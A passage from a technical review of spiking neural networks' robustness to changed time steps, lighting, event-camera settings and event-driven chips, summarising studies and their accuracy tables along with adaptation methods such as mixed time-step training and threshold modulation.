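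The Integral method preserves the number of spikes per step, and the time-constant method preserves the number per millisecond. If the step is halved, the Integral method makes the neuron fire about twice as often per millisecond. The time-constant method roughly halves the spikes per step, so the next layer receives too little input. Karilanova and colleagues adapt only the first normalisation layer, so the stored statistics of the second one still fit the original number of spikes per step, which favours the Integral method.

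### Results after rescaling

Each cell in the next table gives accuracy in per cent after halving the step length and after doubling it. The last column is for networks trained at the step length used in the test.

| Network | No adaptation | Time constant | Euler | Integral | Trained at test step length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHD, feed-forward | 58.1 / 56.9 | 53.0 / 80.1 | 84.6 / 55.5 | 89.5 / 75.1 | 91.5 / 90.3 |
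| SHD, recurrent | 31.8 / 45.4 | 7.5 / 54.4 | 76.8 / 50.0 | 87.7 / 76.0 | 91.8 / 91.0 |
| Keywords, feed-forward | 40.5 / 54.1 | 38.8 / 55.5 | 92.8 / 45.6 | 93.6 / 59.4 | 92.4 / 93.5 |
| Keywords, recurrent | 22.2 / 32.0 | 1.1 / 6.8 | 94.9 / 49.2 | 94.2 / 42.7 | 95.7 / 95.9 |
| N-MNIST, feed-forward | 95.4 / 96.4 | 97.2 / 98.2 | 98.4 / 88.9 | 98.5 / 98.3 | 98.6 / 98.7 |
| N-MNIST, recurrent | 97.2 / 97.5 | 73.8 / 81.2 | 98.3 / 75.6 | 98.5 / 98.0 | 98.5 / 98.5 |

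When the step length is halved, the Integral method recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy. The time-constant method does worse than no adaptation on both speech datasets, which is consistent with the expected shortage of spikes. Larger changes are harder to correct. When the step is ten times shorter, the Integral method raises the feed-forward SHD network's accuracy from 9.6 per cent to 70.4 per cent, but the recurrent network reaches only 45.4 per cent with the same method.

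For shorter steps, a simpler remedy is to add up the fine bins in pairs before they reach the network. This reproduces the training data exactly. The feed-forward network then scores 90.3 per cent on SHD and 93.5 per cent on the keywords, about the same as with the Integral method, in half as many steps.

Karilanova and colleagues suggest that the Integral method could also save training time. Training the feed-forward keyword network took 106 minutes on fine bins but 15 minutes on bins four times as wide. After adaptation, the network trained on wide bins scored 93.8 per cent on fine bins, compared with 92.4 per cent for the network trained on fine bins. It also scored 93.8 per cent on wide bins, so switching to fine bins did not make it more accurate, but the switch could still be useful where a device needs to update its answer more often.

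### Why longer steps are harder to correct

When the step length is doubled, the Integral method raises the feed-forward network's score on SHD only from 56.9 to 75.1 per cent. A network trained on the wide bins scores 90.3 per cent, so they still contain the necessary information. On the keywords, the Integral method reaches 59.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points between runs, while training on wide bins gives 93.5 per cent.

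The researchers also left the network unchanged and fed it each wide bin twice, which restores the original number of steps. The feed-forward SHD network then scored 89.3 per cent and the recurrent one 89.9 per cent. Most of the loss therefore comes from running the trained network with fewer, longer steps. Repeating the bins avoids most of the loss but takes twice as much computation as feeding in each bin once.

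A shortage of spikes is a likely cause. With double-length steps, the Integral method roughly halves the number of spikes over a recording. In an example from Karilanova and colleagues, a neuron in the first hidden layer fired four times both in the original network and when the bins were repeated, but only twice with the Integral method. The time-constant method, which preserves the number of spikes per millisecond, does better on feed-forward SHD, with 80.1 per cent. It does worse than the Integral method in all three recurrent networks, where the doubled number of spikes per step also feeds back into the same layer.

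The Euler method can fail completely with longer steps. If the step length triples, a neuron with α = 0.5 gets a leak factor of 1 + 3 × (0.5 − 1), or −0.5, so its potential changes sign at every step instead of decaying smoothly. On SHD with triple-length steps, the feed-forward network scored 7.1 per cent with the Euler method, close to the 5 per cent expected from guessing.

The asymmetry appears even in a single neuron. Karilanova and colleagues simulated 1,000 random pairs of neurons and inputs and measured how closely the adapted potential followed the original, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The Integral method scored 0.97 when the step was halved and 0.92 when it was doubled. In further simulations, raising the threshold generally improved the match, which became almost perfect when the neuron stopped firing. A neuron that never fires is a linear system, so the spikes limit how well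 the conversion works.

How the software fills the bins also matters. Some software records only whether a bin contains any spikes, so two spikes in a bin count as one. On these binary bins, the feed-forward SHD network converted by the Integral method scored only 60.0 per cent when the step was halved and 28.0 per cent when it was doubled. A network trained and tested on the wide binary bins scored 87.9 per cent. The conversion is therefore not reliable for every kind of event data, even when the ratio of the step lengths is known.

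### Conventional recurrent networks

Karilanova and colleagues tested no conventional networks, but He and colleagues had compared them with spiking networks on N-MNIST. They trained an SNN, a simple recurrent network and an LSTM (a recurrent network with gated memory cells), each with one hidden layer of 512 units, using 15 steps of 3 milliseconds. They then tested the networks with shorter steps over the same 45 milliseconds of each recording, so only the temporal resolution changed. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

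| Network | 3 ms (training) | 2 ms | 1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNN | 98.2 | 97.3 | 96.0 |
| SNN with rescaled leak | 98.2 | 97.8 | 97.0 |
| SNN with recurrent connections | 98.3 | 97.6 | 73.5 |
| Simple recurrent network | 98.2 | 97.1 | 78.3 |
| LSTM | 98.7 | 98.0 | 77.8 |

With 1-millisecond steps, the ordinary SNN lost 2 points, while the simple recurrent network lost 20 and the LSTM 21. Rescaling the leak halved the SNN's drop. Spikes do not explain the SNN's clear advantage, because when He and colleagues added trainable connections between the neurons of its hidden layer, it lost 25 points, more than either conventional network.

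The recurrent connections are a more likely cause. At 1 millisecond, each network applies its recurrent weights three times as often as in training, and any mismatch can grow as the signals circulate. In the ordinary SNN, each neuron feeds back only to itself, through a leak factor below 1, so old errors fade. The recurrent SNNs' larger losses on speech fit this explanation. But on N-MNIST, the recurrent network of Karilanova and colleagues did slightly better than the feed-forward one when the step was halved. When the step was cut to a tenth, the recurrent network fell to 18.5 per cent and the feed-forward network to 47.9 per cent.

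The SNN of He and colleagues also had very little memory that a changed time step could affect. Its neurons kept only 30 per cent of their potential after each 3-millisecond step, which corresponds to a time constant of 2.5 milliseconds. Its advantage might be smaller on a task that needs longer memory. Cramer and colleagues trained an LSTM on SHD in 10-millisecond bins and reached 89.0 per cent accuracy, but they did not test it with other bin widths, which a direct comparison on speech would require.

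Conventional state-space models would be another useful comparison, because the Integral conversion is exact for their linear part if the input is constant within each step. Karilanova and colleagues cite earlier work that ran such models at changed rates. One example is an object detector for event cameras that was trained with a penalty on high-frequency activity to help it work at other rates. They did not test any of these models alongside their SNNs, so it is unclear how much the spikes reduce accuracy.

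### Mixed Time-step Training

The conversion methods require the ratio of the step lengths. In *Temporal Flexibility in Spiking Neural Networks*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead train one set of weights to work with many different numbers of time steps. They began with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which contains small images in 100 categories. The images are static, so only the number of time steps, T, changes. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

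| Training | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 4 | T = 5 | T = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, trained at T = 6 | 70.1 | 72.8 | 74.2 | 75.1 | 75.6 |
| A separate network for each T | 72.9 | 73.9 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 75.6 |
| One network, trained with random T | 73.5 | 74.2 | 75.1 | 75.3 | 75.8 |

The network trained at T = 6 loses 5.5 points of accuracy when it runs for two steps. The mismatch between training and testing accounts for 2.8 of those points, because a network trained for two steps is also less accurate. At T = 5, the mismatch causes no loss. These losses are small compared with those on speech, where the step length changed.

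The network in the last row was trained with three randomly chosen values of T for every weight update, and it did slightly better than the separately trained networks at every T. In Mixed Time-step Training (MTT), Du and colleagues extend this idea by dividing the network into stages and assigning each stage a random number of steps from 1 to a maximum. If each of ResNet-18's eight blocks can have one to six steps, there are 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, possible combinations.

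A connecting module adjusts the spike trains between stages, adding up groups of neighbouring steps if the next stage has fewer steps and repeating steps if it has more. These are the same operations Karilanova and colleagues applied to the input data, so MTT exposes the inner layers to changes of resolution during training. Each update combines the gradients from three random assignments, and an epoch takes 1.6 to 1.8 times as long as in standard training. After training, Du and colleagues recalculate the batch normalisation statistics from ten batches of training data; accuracy drops sharply without this step.

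A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with at most six steps scored 72.1 per cent with one step, 78.5 per cent with four and 79.4 per cent with 64. Unlike the networks of Ledinauskas and colleagues, it kept improving when tested with more steps than were used in training. On ImageNet, a ResNet-34 trained with MTT scored 65.2 per cent with two steps and 68.3 per cent with six.

Du and colleagues also tested event-camera recordings of CIFAR-10 pictures (CIFAR10-DVS). They divided each recording into T frames, so a larger T meant shorter time steps. A network trained in the standard way with ten frames transferred poorly to other values of T, while the MTT network remained accurate over a wide range. Kowalczyk and colleagues found that training with varied noise helped both conventional and spiking networks. Du and colleagues did not test whether training with varied time steps would also help conventional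 recurrent networks.

### Chips without a time step

Some neuromorphic chips have no time step. Each neuron updates as soon as a spike arrives and sends its own spike onward immediately. If the neuron has a leak, its potential is multiplied by exp(−d/τ), where d is the real time since the last input, so the leak is correct for any interval between events. But most of these chips mainly support neurons without a leak, and Du and colleagues used such neurons in their event-driven tests.

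Even without a leak, an event-driven chip can give different results from a network with time steps. Suppose a neuron with a threshold of 1 receives inputs of +0.6, +0.6 and −0.5 within one time step. Software that adds them up first gets 0.7, so the neuron does not fire. On an event-driven chip, the first two inputs raise the potential to 1.2 and trigger a spike before the third arrives. If the negative input arrives first, the neuron does not fire.

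Time steps also limit how many spikes a neuron can send. Inputs that add up to 2.3 can trigger two spikes on the chip, but an ordinary simulated neuron sends only one per step. To reduce this difference, Du and colleagues allowed several spikes per step during training. With very short steps, each step contains at most one event, and the simulation and the chip agree. Moving a network to such a chip therefore resembles an extreme increase in T.

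The researchers tested an N-MNIST network on Speck, a commercial event-driven chip. The number of output spikes differed by 28.8 per cent between the time-step software and the chip, and by 2.8 per cent between two identical runs on the chip. The larger networks did not fit on the chip, so they ran them in an event-driven simulator. On N-MNIST, the simulator's output differed from the chip's by only 3.9 per cent. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

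| Dataset | Training | Time-step software | Event-driven | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST (chip) | standard | 98.1 | 92.8 | 5.3 |
| N-MNIST (chip) | MTT | 99.2 | 98.6 | 0.6 |
| DVS Gesture (simulator) | standard | 88.7 | 80.7 | 8.0 |
| DVS Gesture (simulator) | MTT | 88.3 | 81.8 | 6.5 |
| CIFAR10-DVS (simulator) | standard | 74.7 | 48.4 | 26.3 |
| CIFAR10-DVS (simulator) | MTT | 75.2 | 58.5 | 16.7 |

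MTT nearly removes the loss on N-MNIST and reduces it by more than a third on CIFAR10-DVS. On DVS Gesture, the event-driven scores differ by only three recordings, assuming a test set of 264, so the benefit could be due to chance. Standard training for DVS Gesture used 40 steps instead of 10, which brings it closer to event-driven operation and may leave less for MTT to improve.

This mismatch is a weakness of spiking networks. A conventional layer adds up all its inputs before applying its activation function, so their order does not matter. In an SNN, changing the order of the inputs can create or remove a spike, and the change can spread through later layers. CIFAR10-DVS needed by far the largest of the three networks, with 9.2 million weights, and even after MTT that network lost 17 points without time steps.

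## Recordings from real event cameras under different light and settings

Most of the tests so far altered recordings in software. In a real camera, a change of light can remove events, delay them and add spurious ones at once, and a change of settings can alter the event count for the same scene. The largest studies of these shifts used conventional networks, so they describe how the data change, but an SNN might respond differently. A few studies ran spiking networks on recordings made in different light, but only one trained a network in one light and tested it in others.

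### How light changes the event stream

With an ideal pixel and a contrast threshold of 0.2, the passing object in the earlier example triggered two ON events in full light and in half the light. But a real pixel also has a dark current, which flows even without light, and the pixel responds to the total. If the dark current is equivalent to 1 unit of intensity, the same object triggers fewer events as the light falls:

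| Light on the scene | Intensity | Log change with dark current | ON events |
|---|---|---|---|
| full | 100 to 150 | 0.40 | 2 |
| a tenth | 10 to 15 | 0.37 | 1 |
| a hundredth | 1 to 1.5 | 0.22 | 1 |
| a thousandth | 0.1 to 0.15 | 0.04 | 0 |

In *Ev-TTA*, Kim, Hwang and Kim (2022) attribute the heavy noise in dim recordings mainly to dark current. They observed that this noise comes in bursts of mostly one polarity.

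Ben Miled and colleagues explain that light itself is another source of noise because photons arrive at random. If a pixel averages over 10,000 photons, the standard deviation is about 1 per cent of the signal, and a chance change of 20 per cent practically never happens. With 100 photons, the standard deviation is 10 per cent, so a 20 per cent change is only two standard deviations.

Dim light also slows the pixel, because a smaller current takes longer to charge its circuit. The slower response averages out some of the photon noise, but it also makes the pixel miss events. If the object covers the pixel for 10 milliseconds, a pixel with a response time of 1 millisecond sends both ON events, the first after 0.7 milliseconds. With a response time of 10 milliseconds it sends only one, after 6.8 milliseconds, and with 100 milliseconds it sends none. A slower object would still trigger events,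 so as the light dims, events from fast motion are lost first. Missing and mistimed events were also the corruptions that hurt the spiking ConvLSTM most on DVS Gesture-C.

Flicker, by contrast, can add events. A lamp on 50-hertz mains brightens and dims 100 times a second, and Ben Miled and colleagues found evenly spaced clusters of events around such lamps. If the lamp's output swings between 75 and 125 per cent of its average, the logarithm of the light intensity changes by 0.51, which is enough for two ON and two OFF events per cycle. Every pixel pointed at a surface lit by the lamp then sends 400 events a second, even when nothing moves. A swing between 95 and 105 per cent is too small to trigger any events.

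Light level does not reliably predict the number of events. In *Enhancing SNN-based Spatio-Temporal Learning*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) recorded sign language under LED lamps at about 300 and 150 lux and under natural light at 300 to 850 lux. The two LED conditions gave similar event rates, and natural light gave a lower one. They attribute the difference partly to LED flicker too fast to see, and partly to smaller relative changes in natural light.

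Ben Miled and colleagues saw many pixels fire at once in direct sun and then stop responding until the light dimmed. Pixels that were not saturated became less sensitive and missed real changes.

The contrast threshold determines how many events a change in brightness triggers. An edge that doubles the brightness raises its natural logarithm by 0.69, which triggers two events at a threshold of 0.25, one at 0.5 and none at 0.75. According to *DA4Event* (Planamente, Plizzari et al., 2021), the threshold in a real camera is typically unknown and may drift. A network can therefore face this shift even if nobody changes the settings.

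### Driving by day and by night

In *Towards Closing the Domain Gap with Event Cameras* (December 2025), Sevinc, Wu and Cruz measured how well event data transfer between day and night. They used DDD20, a collection of drives recorded with a sensor that produces events and greyscale images at the same time. A conventional ResNet-50 predicted the steering wheel angle from either a greyscale image or a frame containing 50 milliseconds of events.

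They took about 130,000 matching frames from day drives and as many from night drives. They used the first 85 per cent of each drive for training and the rest for testing. A day-biased training set had all the day frames plus fewer night frames, in a ratio of at most 80 to 20, and a night-biased set had the reverse. They also trained networks on only day frames or only night frames. Before training, they removed frames recorded at low speed or with extreme steering angles, and most frames of straight driving.

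From day to night, the average pixel value fell by 91 per cent in the greyscale images but by only 7 per cent in the event frames. The event data changed more than that 7 per cent suggests, because the standard deviation of the event frames fell by about a third, from 35.7 to 24.4.

The next table gives the root-mean-square error of the steering angle in degrees, so lower is better.

| Test light and sensor | Mostly same light in training | Mostly other light | Only same light | Only other light |
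|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, events | 11.6 | 17.3 | 11.8 | 22.1 |
| Day, greyscale | 16.5 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 21.4 |
| Night, events | 8.1 | 11.8 | 7.1 | 20.8 |
| Night, greyscale | 12.6 | 18.1 | 13.1 | 21.4 |

The event camera had the lower error in every comparison of biased networks. At night, even the day-biased event network had a lower error (11.8 degrees) than the night-biased greyscale network (12.6 degrees).

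The shift added less error for events than for greyscale at night, but more by day. Training mostly by day added 3.7 degrees to the night error for events and 5.5 for greyscale, while training mostly at night added 5.7 degrees to the daytime error for events and 2.7 for greyscale. Sevinc and colleagues' conclusion that the event camera has smaller losses in absolute terms therefore holds only at night. As a percentage of the matched error, the event network lost about as much as the greyscale one at night (46 against 44 per cent) and three times as much by day (49 against 16 per cent).

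Networks trained in only one lighting condition failed in the other with either sensor. Their predictions explained almost none of the variation in steering, so they did hardly better than always predicting the average angle. Always predicting the average gives an error of about 21 degrees for both sensors, so the event network's error rises more mainly because it starts lower.

Adding a modest share of frames from the other lighting condition helped the event network far more than the greyscale network. It cut the day-trained event network's error at night from 20.8 to 11.8 degrees, but cut the greyscale network's only from 21.4 to 18.1 degrees.

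The added frames, however, come from the same drives as the test frames, so part of the benefit may come from training on the same roads rather than in the same light. Likewise, the failure after training in one light may partly come from unfamiliar roads. The effect of changing roads can be large. On DDD17, the predecessor of DDD20, Kim, Hwang and Kim trained a conventional network on one city drive by day. Its error was 16.1 degrees on a city drive at night and 43.0 degrees on another city drive by day. Sevinc and colleagues also chose the best training epoch by its test score, which makes all their reported errors somewhat too low.

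The input would change in the same way for an SNN, but the size of the loss might differ. An event delayed by a few milliseconds usually still falls in the same 50-millisecond frame, but an SNN with 1-millisecond steps would receive it several steps late.

The earlier paper *Learning to Detect Objects with a 1 Megapixel Event Camera* (2020) reports that a non-spiking detector trained only on daylight recordings also worked on night recordings, where a detector for ordinary images did poorly. This evidence of transfer from day to night is weaker because the paper shows the night results only as example pictures, without accuracy figures.

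### Camera settings and object detection

Saha, Schuster and Stricker (2026), in *Sensor Generalization for Adaptive Sensing in Event-based Object Detection*, examined the camera's settings separately from the light. They want a camera that adjusts itself to save energy, which requires a detector that still works after each adjustment. They used CARLA, a driving simulator, because it can repeat the same routes with different settings. They recorded 65 minutes of driving with each of 14 combinations of settings, about 15 hours in all, and tested the detectors in towns not seen in training.

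They varied four settings:

- the threshold for ON events, from 0.25 to 1.0
- the threshold for OFF events, over the same range
- the refractory period, from 0.01 to 50 milliseconds
- the field of view, from 45 to 160 degrees

Neither detector was a spiking network. RVT combines convolution, attention and LSTM memory, and SSMS replaces the LSTM with state-space layers. Saha and colleagues trained one version of each on the standard setting and another on seven settings, mostly the extremes of each range. The table shows average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how well a detector finds vehicles and how accurately it draws boxes around them. Each cell gives the score for the version trained on one setting, then the score for the version trained on seven.

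| Test setting | RVT | SSMS |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (thresholds 0.5, 0.01 ms, 90°) | 45.6 / 44.1 | 49.1 / 50.6 |
| Thresholds 0.25 | 44.5 / 45.9 | 52.0 / 53.9 |
| Thresholds 0.75 (not in training) | 35.7 / 37.7 | 38.7 / 42.0 |
| Thresholds 1.0 | 23.7 / 30.2 | 26.7 / 33.0 |
| Refractory period 50 ms | 44.6 / 44.1 | 48.7 / 50.1 |
| Field of view 45° | 31.5 / 35.6 | 34.7 / 41.3 |
| Field of view 135° (not in training) | 31.2 / 36.0 | 32.1 / 41.3 |
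| Field of view 160° | 7.3 / 17.1 | 7.1 / 17.6 |

Doubling the thresholds roughly halved the scores of the detectors trained on one setting, while halving the thresholds did little harm and even helped SSMS. But the input format caps the event count in each bin, which protects these detectors from dense data. An SNN that receives every event lacks this protection. In a real camera, a lower threshold would also let more noise through.

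Training on seven settings recovered 6 to 7 points at the highest threshold. The rest of the loss may be impossible to recover, because a pixel must become 2.7 times as bright to trigger an ON event at that threshold. Saha and colleagues did not train a detector on that threshold alone, which would have distinguished the loss due to missing information from the loss due to unfamiliar data.

The refractory period had almost no effect on these detectors. When it is 50 milliseconds, a pixel can send only about one event per input window, so the detectors evidently need little more than the positions of edges. The spiking ConvLSTM scored only 37 per cent on gestures with a longer refractory period. The task, the severity and the network all differ between these tests, so spiking may not be the reason for the difference in results.

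The largest losses came from the field of view, which makes objects look smaller or distorted. An ordinary camera would have the same problem.

Training on several settings also improved the detectors on combinations that were not in the training data. One test used an ON threshold of 0.3, an OFF threshold of 0.9, a refractory period of 15 milliseconds and a field of view of 130 degrees. RVT improved from 27.1 to 31.0 and SSMS from 30.9 to 37.3. At the standard setting, RVT lost 1.5 points and SSMS gained 1.5. Kowalczyk and colleagues found a similar benefit from varied noise in training, for both a spiking and a conventional network, but nobody appears to have tried varied camera settings with an SNN.

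### Simulated events and extreme light in earlier work

Researchers mostly wanted to train networks on simulated events and use them with real cameras before they began studying the effect of camera settings in its own right. Planamente and colleagues trained a conventional ResNet-34 on simulated versions of the N-Caltech101 recordings. It classified 81.0 per cent of the real recordings correctly, compared with 88.1 per cent for a network trained on real ones. The gap depended on how they turned the events into images, and was wider (58.3 compared with 76.5 per cent) with a format that condenses the whole recording into a single frame.

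Part of the gap came from the simulator's contrast threshold. Accuracy was 76.8 per cent with a threshold of 0.06, and the 81.0 per cent above came from a threshold of 0.15, an estimate of the real camera's value. Drawing the threshold at random between 0.05 and 0.5 gave 82.3 per cent, so varying it worked at least as well as estimating it. When Planamente and colleagues added unlabelled real recordings to the training and rewarded confident predictions on them, accuracy rose to 87.0 per cent with the threshold at 0.15.

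*Ev-TTA* made the adjustment at the time of use. Kim, Hwang and Kim tested conventional classifiers on N-ImageNet, which contains recordings of ImageNet pictures on a screen. The dataset has nine extra test sets, five with different camera movements and four with different brightness. Accuracy on the original recordings was 46.8 per cent, averaged over six ways of turning events into images. The table shows some of the changed sets.

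| Test set | No adaptation (%) | With Ev-TTA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest camera movement | 24.8 | 44.5 |
| Low light, harder set | 21.5 | 29.5 |
| Low light, easier set | 30.3 | 38.4 |
| Other brightness change, first set | 36.6 | 47.5 |
| Other brightness change, second set | 34.9 | 46.9 |

Ev-TTA cuts each recording into several short slices and adjusts only the batch normalisation layers. The adjustment pushes the predictions for the slices closer together, and makes the prediction for the first slice more confident if it agrees with the majority of the others. If one polarity has far too many events, the method also deletes the events of that polarity that have no neighbour of the opposite polarity. For one of the six input formats, this deletion added 2.4 and 1.6 points on the two low-light sets.

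Without adaptation, the hardest camera movement was almost as damaging as the darkest recordings. Adaptation nearly removed the loss from movement but left much of the loss from darkness, probably because fast movement changes the statistics of the events, whereas darkness also removes events, and adjusting the network cannot recover them.

Differences between days had a milder effect in real traffic recordings. A conventional classifier of cars, trucks and buses, trained on one day's recordings, scored 77.3 per cent on that day and between 70.5 and 83.4 per cent on five others. Training on simulated data caused a larger loss. Classifiers trained on simulated N-ImageNet recordings scored 44 to 55 per cent on simulated test data and 22 to 31 per cent on real data, depending on the input format. Ev-TTA raised the scores on real data to between 35 and 41 per cent.

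Later work covered more kinds of shift. Saha et al. describe FlexEvent and FAOD, two 2024 methods that combine events with colour images to handle changes in inference rate. Saha et al.'s own study extends random thresholds to combinations of settings. Luo et al. and Zhao et al. have since applied test-time adaptation to SNNs.

### Spiking networks in different real light

The most direct evidence on SNNs comes from *Fully Asynchronous Neuromorphic Perception for Mobile Robot Dodging with Loihi Chips* (Jiang, Kong and colleagues, 2024). They recorded a ball or a person approaching an event camera from the left or right, and the network had to identify which side it came from. All training recordings showed the ball indoors at 1,200 lux. The tests used 800 recordings of each object at each of four light levels, 1,200 and 15 lux indoors and 10,000 and 25 lux outdoors.

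Two of the four networks were spiking. The frame SNN received the same event frame at every time step, while the timed SNN received each event at the step matching its timestamp. Of the two conventional networks, one also used event frames and the other used an event spike tensor, a learned format that preserves some of the timing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Network | Ball, 1,200 lux | Ball, 15 lux | Ball, 25 lux outdoors | Person, 1,200 lux | Person, 15 lux |
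|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, frames | 97.1 | 93.6 | 97.6 | 97.3 | 97.8 |
| Conventional, spike tensor | 97.8 | 97.3 | 97.9 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| SNN, frames | 96.7 | 89.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 94.6 |
| SNN, timed events | 98.0 | 97.3 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 97.5 |

At 15 lux, the frame SNN lost 6.9 points on the ball, twice as much as the conventional network with the same kind of input. On the person it lost 3.1 points, while the conventional network did not get worse. Both differences are at least two standard errors. The timed SNN lost less than a point in each case, about the same as the spike-tensor network on the ball. Spiking therefore made the frame-based system more sensitive to dim light, but the SNN that used event timing was as robust as the better conventional network.

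Repeating the frame may explain the weakness, because it turns each isolated noise event into a constant input, like the hot pixels that harmed the SNN of Barchid and colleagues. The membrane potentials in these networks keep 97 per cent of their value at each step, so an event repeated for 50 steps has about 25 times the effect of a single event. Repetition amplifies real events equally, but the neuron can no longer use timing to tell a burst from scattered noise.

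The comparison is limited because the SNNs ran on Intel's Loihi chip with 8-bit weights and the conventional networks ran on a graphics processor, so they differ in precision as well as in spiking. The task also has only two possible answers, and most scores are close to the maximum. Light level alone does not explain the losses, because no network did worse at 25 lux outdoors. Jiang and colleagues attribute the failures at 15 lux to the small number of events from the ball, which increased the effect of noise.

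Other SNN studies include several kinds of light but do not test a shift between them. Zhou and colleagues trained and tested their SNN separately under each kind of light. With event data, it scored 77.1 per cent in natural light, 79.3 per cent under bright LEDs and 76.3 per cent under dim LEDs. With ordinary camera frames, the same design scored 78.6 per cent in natural light but only 66.8 per cent under dim LEDs. The events thus still contained enough information for a similar score under the dim LEDs, but their light level, 150 lux, was ten times that in Jiang and colleagues' hardest test.

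SL-Animals-DVS contains 19 signs for animals, recorded in four sessions with different light. One lighting condition adds so much noise that researchers often report results with and without it, as *Hyperdimensional Decoding of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) explains. *Spike-SLR* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports both for several networks. Without the noisy session, accuracy rose from 89.5 to 90.1 per cent for its spiking transformer and from about 85.4 to 89.1 per cent for a spiking ResNet, but fell from 88.1 to 87.5 per cent for a conventional transformer. Noisy light may therefore be harder for some SNNs. However, the networks had also trained on the noisy session, and with roughly 220 test recordings each score has a standard error of about 2 points.

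Apparently no published results on DVS Gesture, the most common test of SNNs on event data, are broken down by lighting. In *Action Recognition Using Supervised Spiking Neural Networks*, Moqadam Mehr, Kheradpisheh and Farahani (2019) list five lighting labels in the dataset's files: fluorescent, fluorescent with LED, laboratory, LED and natural. They note that lighting can affect the number of spikes, but they pooled all five conditions for training and testing, and reached 97.2 per cent accuracy. *SLAYER* (2018), which introduced a training method for SNNs, reports 93.6 per cent on a split by person, which tests performance on new people but not under new lighting.

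The type of light affects these recordings. *Encoding Event-Based Data With a Hybrid SNN Guided Variational Auto-encoder* (2021) trained a partly spiking network on the light labels, and the network sorted the recordings into clusters by light, with some overlap between LED and the others. A shift test could use the existing data by training an SNN and a matched conventional network on four of the lights and testing them on the fifth. With the usual 264 test recordings, each light would have only about 53, and the standard error near 93 per cent accuracy would be 3.5 points. Rotating the test set through all 29 people would make smaller losses in accuracy detectable.

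## Experiments that try to restore accuracy

Trying to repair a network can also help explain why it failed. No adjustment to the network can recover information that a shift has removed from the input, so if accuracy returns after changing only the firing thresholds, the information was still there and the network was failing to use it. Some repairs use test-time adaptation, which adjusts a deployed network using the unlabelled data it receives. Others change the neurons or the training before deployment.

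### Recalculating the firing threshold

Zhao and colleagues designed Threshold Modulation for neuromorphic chips whose weights stay fixed after deployment. They first train the SNN with batch normalisation of the membrane potentials. Before comparing a potential U with the threshold θ, the network subtracts the mean μ, divides by the standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned scale a and adds a learned shift b. The neuron fires if a·(U − μ)/σ + b is greater than θ. For a positive a, this is the same as comparing U itself with a new threshold:

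θ′ = μ + σ·(θ − b)/a

The deployed network therefore needs no separate normalisation. At every time step it does the following:

1. Each neuron adds its new input to its remaining potential.
2. The network calculates the mean and variance of the potentials in each channel.
3. It updates the stored mean and variance: new value = (1 − m) × stored value + m × measured value.
4. It calculates θ′ from the new mean and variance.
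5. Neurons whose potential exceeds θ′ fire and reset.

Suppose θ = 1, a = 1 and b = 0, and the potentials in a channel had a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 during training. The threshold θ′ is 0.7, and if the potentials follow a bell curve, about 16 per cent of the neurons exceed it. Low contrast shrinks both the mean and the standard deviation to 0.1. The old threshold is now six standard deviations above the mean, so practically no neuron fires. With m = 1, the measured values completely replace the stored ones, θ′ falls to 0.2, and about 16 per cent of the neurons fire again.

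With m = 0.5, the first update would give a mean of 0.15, a variance of 0.13 and a threshold of 0.51, which is still too high for almost every neuron. Zhao and colleagues used m = 1 in their tests on corrupted images, so the statistics came entirely from the current batch, usually 64 images.

### What the recovered accuracy suggests about the cause

The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10-C images that two spiking ResNet-20 networks misclassified at severity 5, before and after adaptation. One used Threshold Modulation. The other had ordinary batch normalisation, and Zhao and colleagues recalculated its mean and variance from each test batch.

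| Corruption | Threshold Modulation: before | after | Ordinary normalisation: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 76.4 | 18.9 | 78.0 | 16.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 72.5 | 34.7 | 73.0 | 32.4 |
| Impulse noise | 71.3 | 40.0 | 69.3 | 38.7 |
| Pixelation | 59.5 | 24.7 | 59.0 | 24.0 |
| Defocus blur | 48.1 | 17.2 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| Fog | 33.9 | 20.2 | 34.2 | 18.1 |
| JPEG compression | 27.0 | 27.8 | 28.4 | 25.7 |
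| Brightness | 11.3 | 11.7 | 11.8 | 10.6 |
| Average of 15 types | 46.7 | 25.2 | 48.0 | 23.7 |

On three other spiking architectures, Threshold Modulation lowered the average error by 19 to 22 points.

Low contrast raised this ResNet-20's error rate by 69.4 percentage points, from 7.0 per cent on clean images, and new thresholds removed 57.5 of those points. Most of the added error therefore came from thresholds that no longer suited the signal rather than from missing information. This supports the earlier calculation in which low contrast silenced nearly all the neurons.

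Gaussian noise added almost as much error, 65.5 points, but new thresholds removed only 37.8, probably because noise changes both how many neurons fire and which ones, and Threshold Modulation corrects only the number. The brightness corruption added little error, and new thresholds left it about the same.

Zhao and colleagues also plotted firing rates under low contrast. The rates moved away from their clean distribution, and Threshold Modulation brought them closer to it. That correction is partly built into the method, since the threshold follows the distribution of the potentials. The recovered accuracy is better evidence that drifted statistics caused the errors.

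Recalculating ordinary batch normalisation, a method from research on conventional networks, worked just as well, so the underlying problem may not be specific to spiking networks. However, Zhao and colleagues did not test a conventional network, so an SNN may still lose more accuracy from the same drift than a conventional network.

Other ways of changing the threshold did not help. Zhao and colleagues compared Threshold Modulation with thresholds that the network learns, and with neurons like those of Bellec and colleagues, whose threshold rises after each spike. They label this comparison as Gaussian noise, but Threshold Modulation's accuracies, 53.28 per cent before adaptation and 74.82 per cent after, match its averages over all 15 corruptions. Under Gaussian noise alone, its accuracies would be 27.5 and 65.3 per cent.

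Adjusting the learned thresholds during use lowered accuracy from 51.9 to 49.3 per cent. The network whose thresholds rise after each spike scored 31.6 per cent, but it reached only 63.9 per cent on clean images, so this result is weak evidence about its robustness.

### Single images, new kinds of digits and energy

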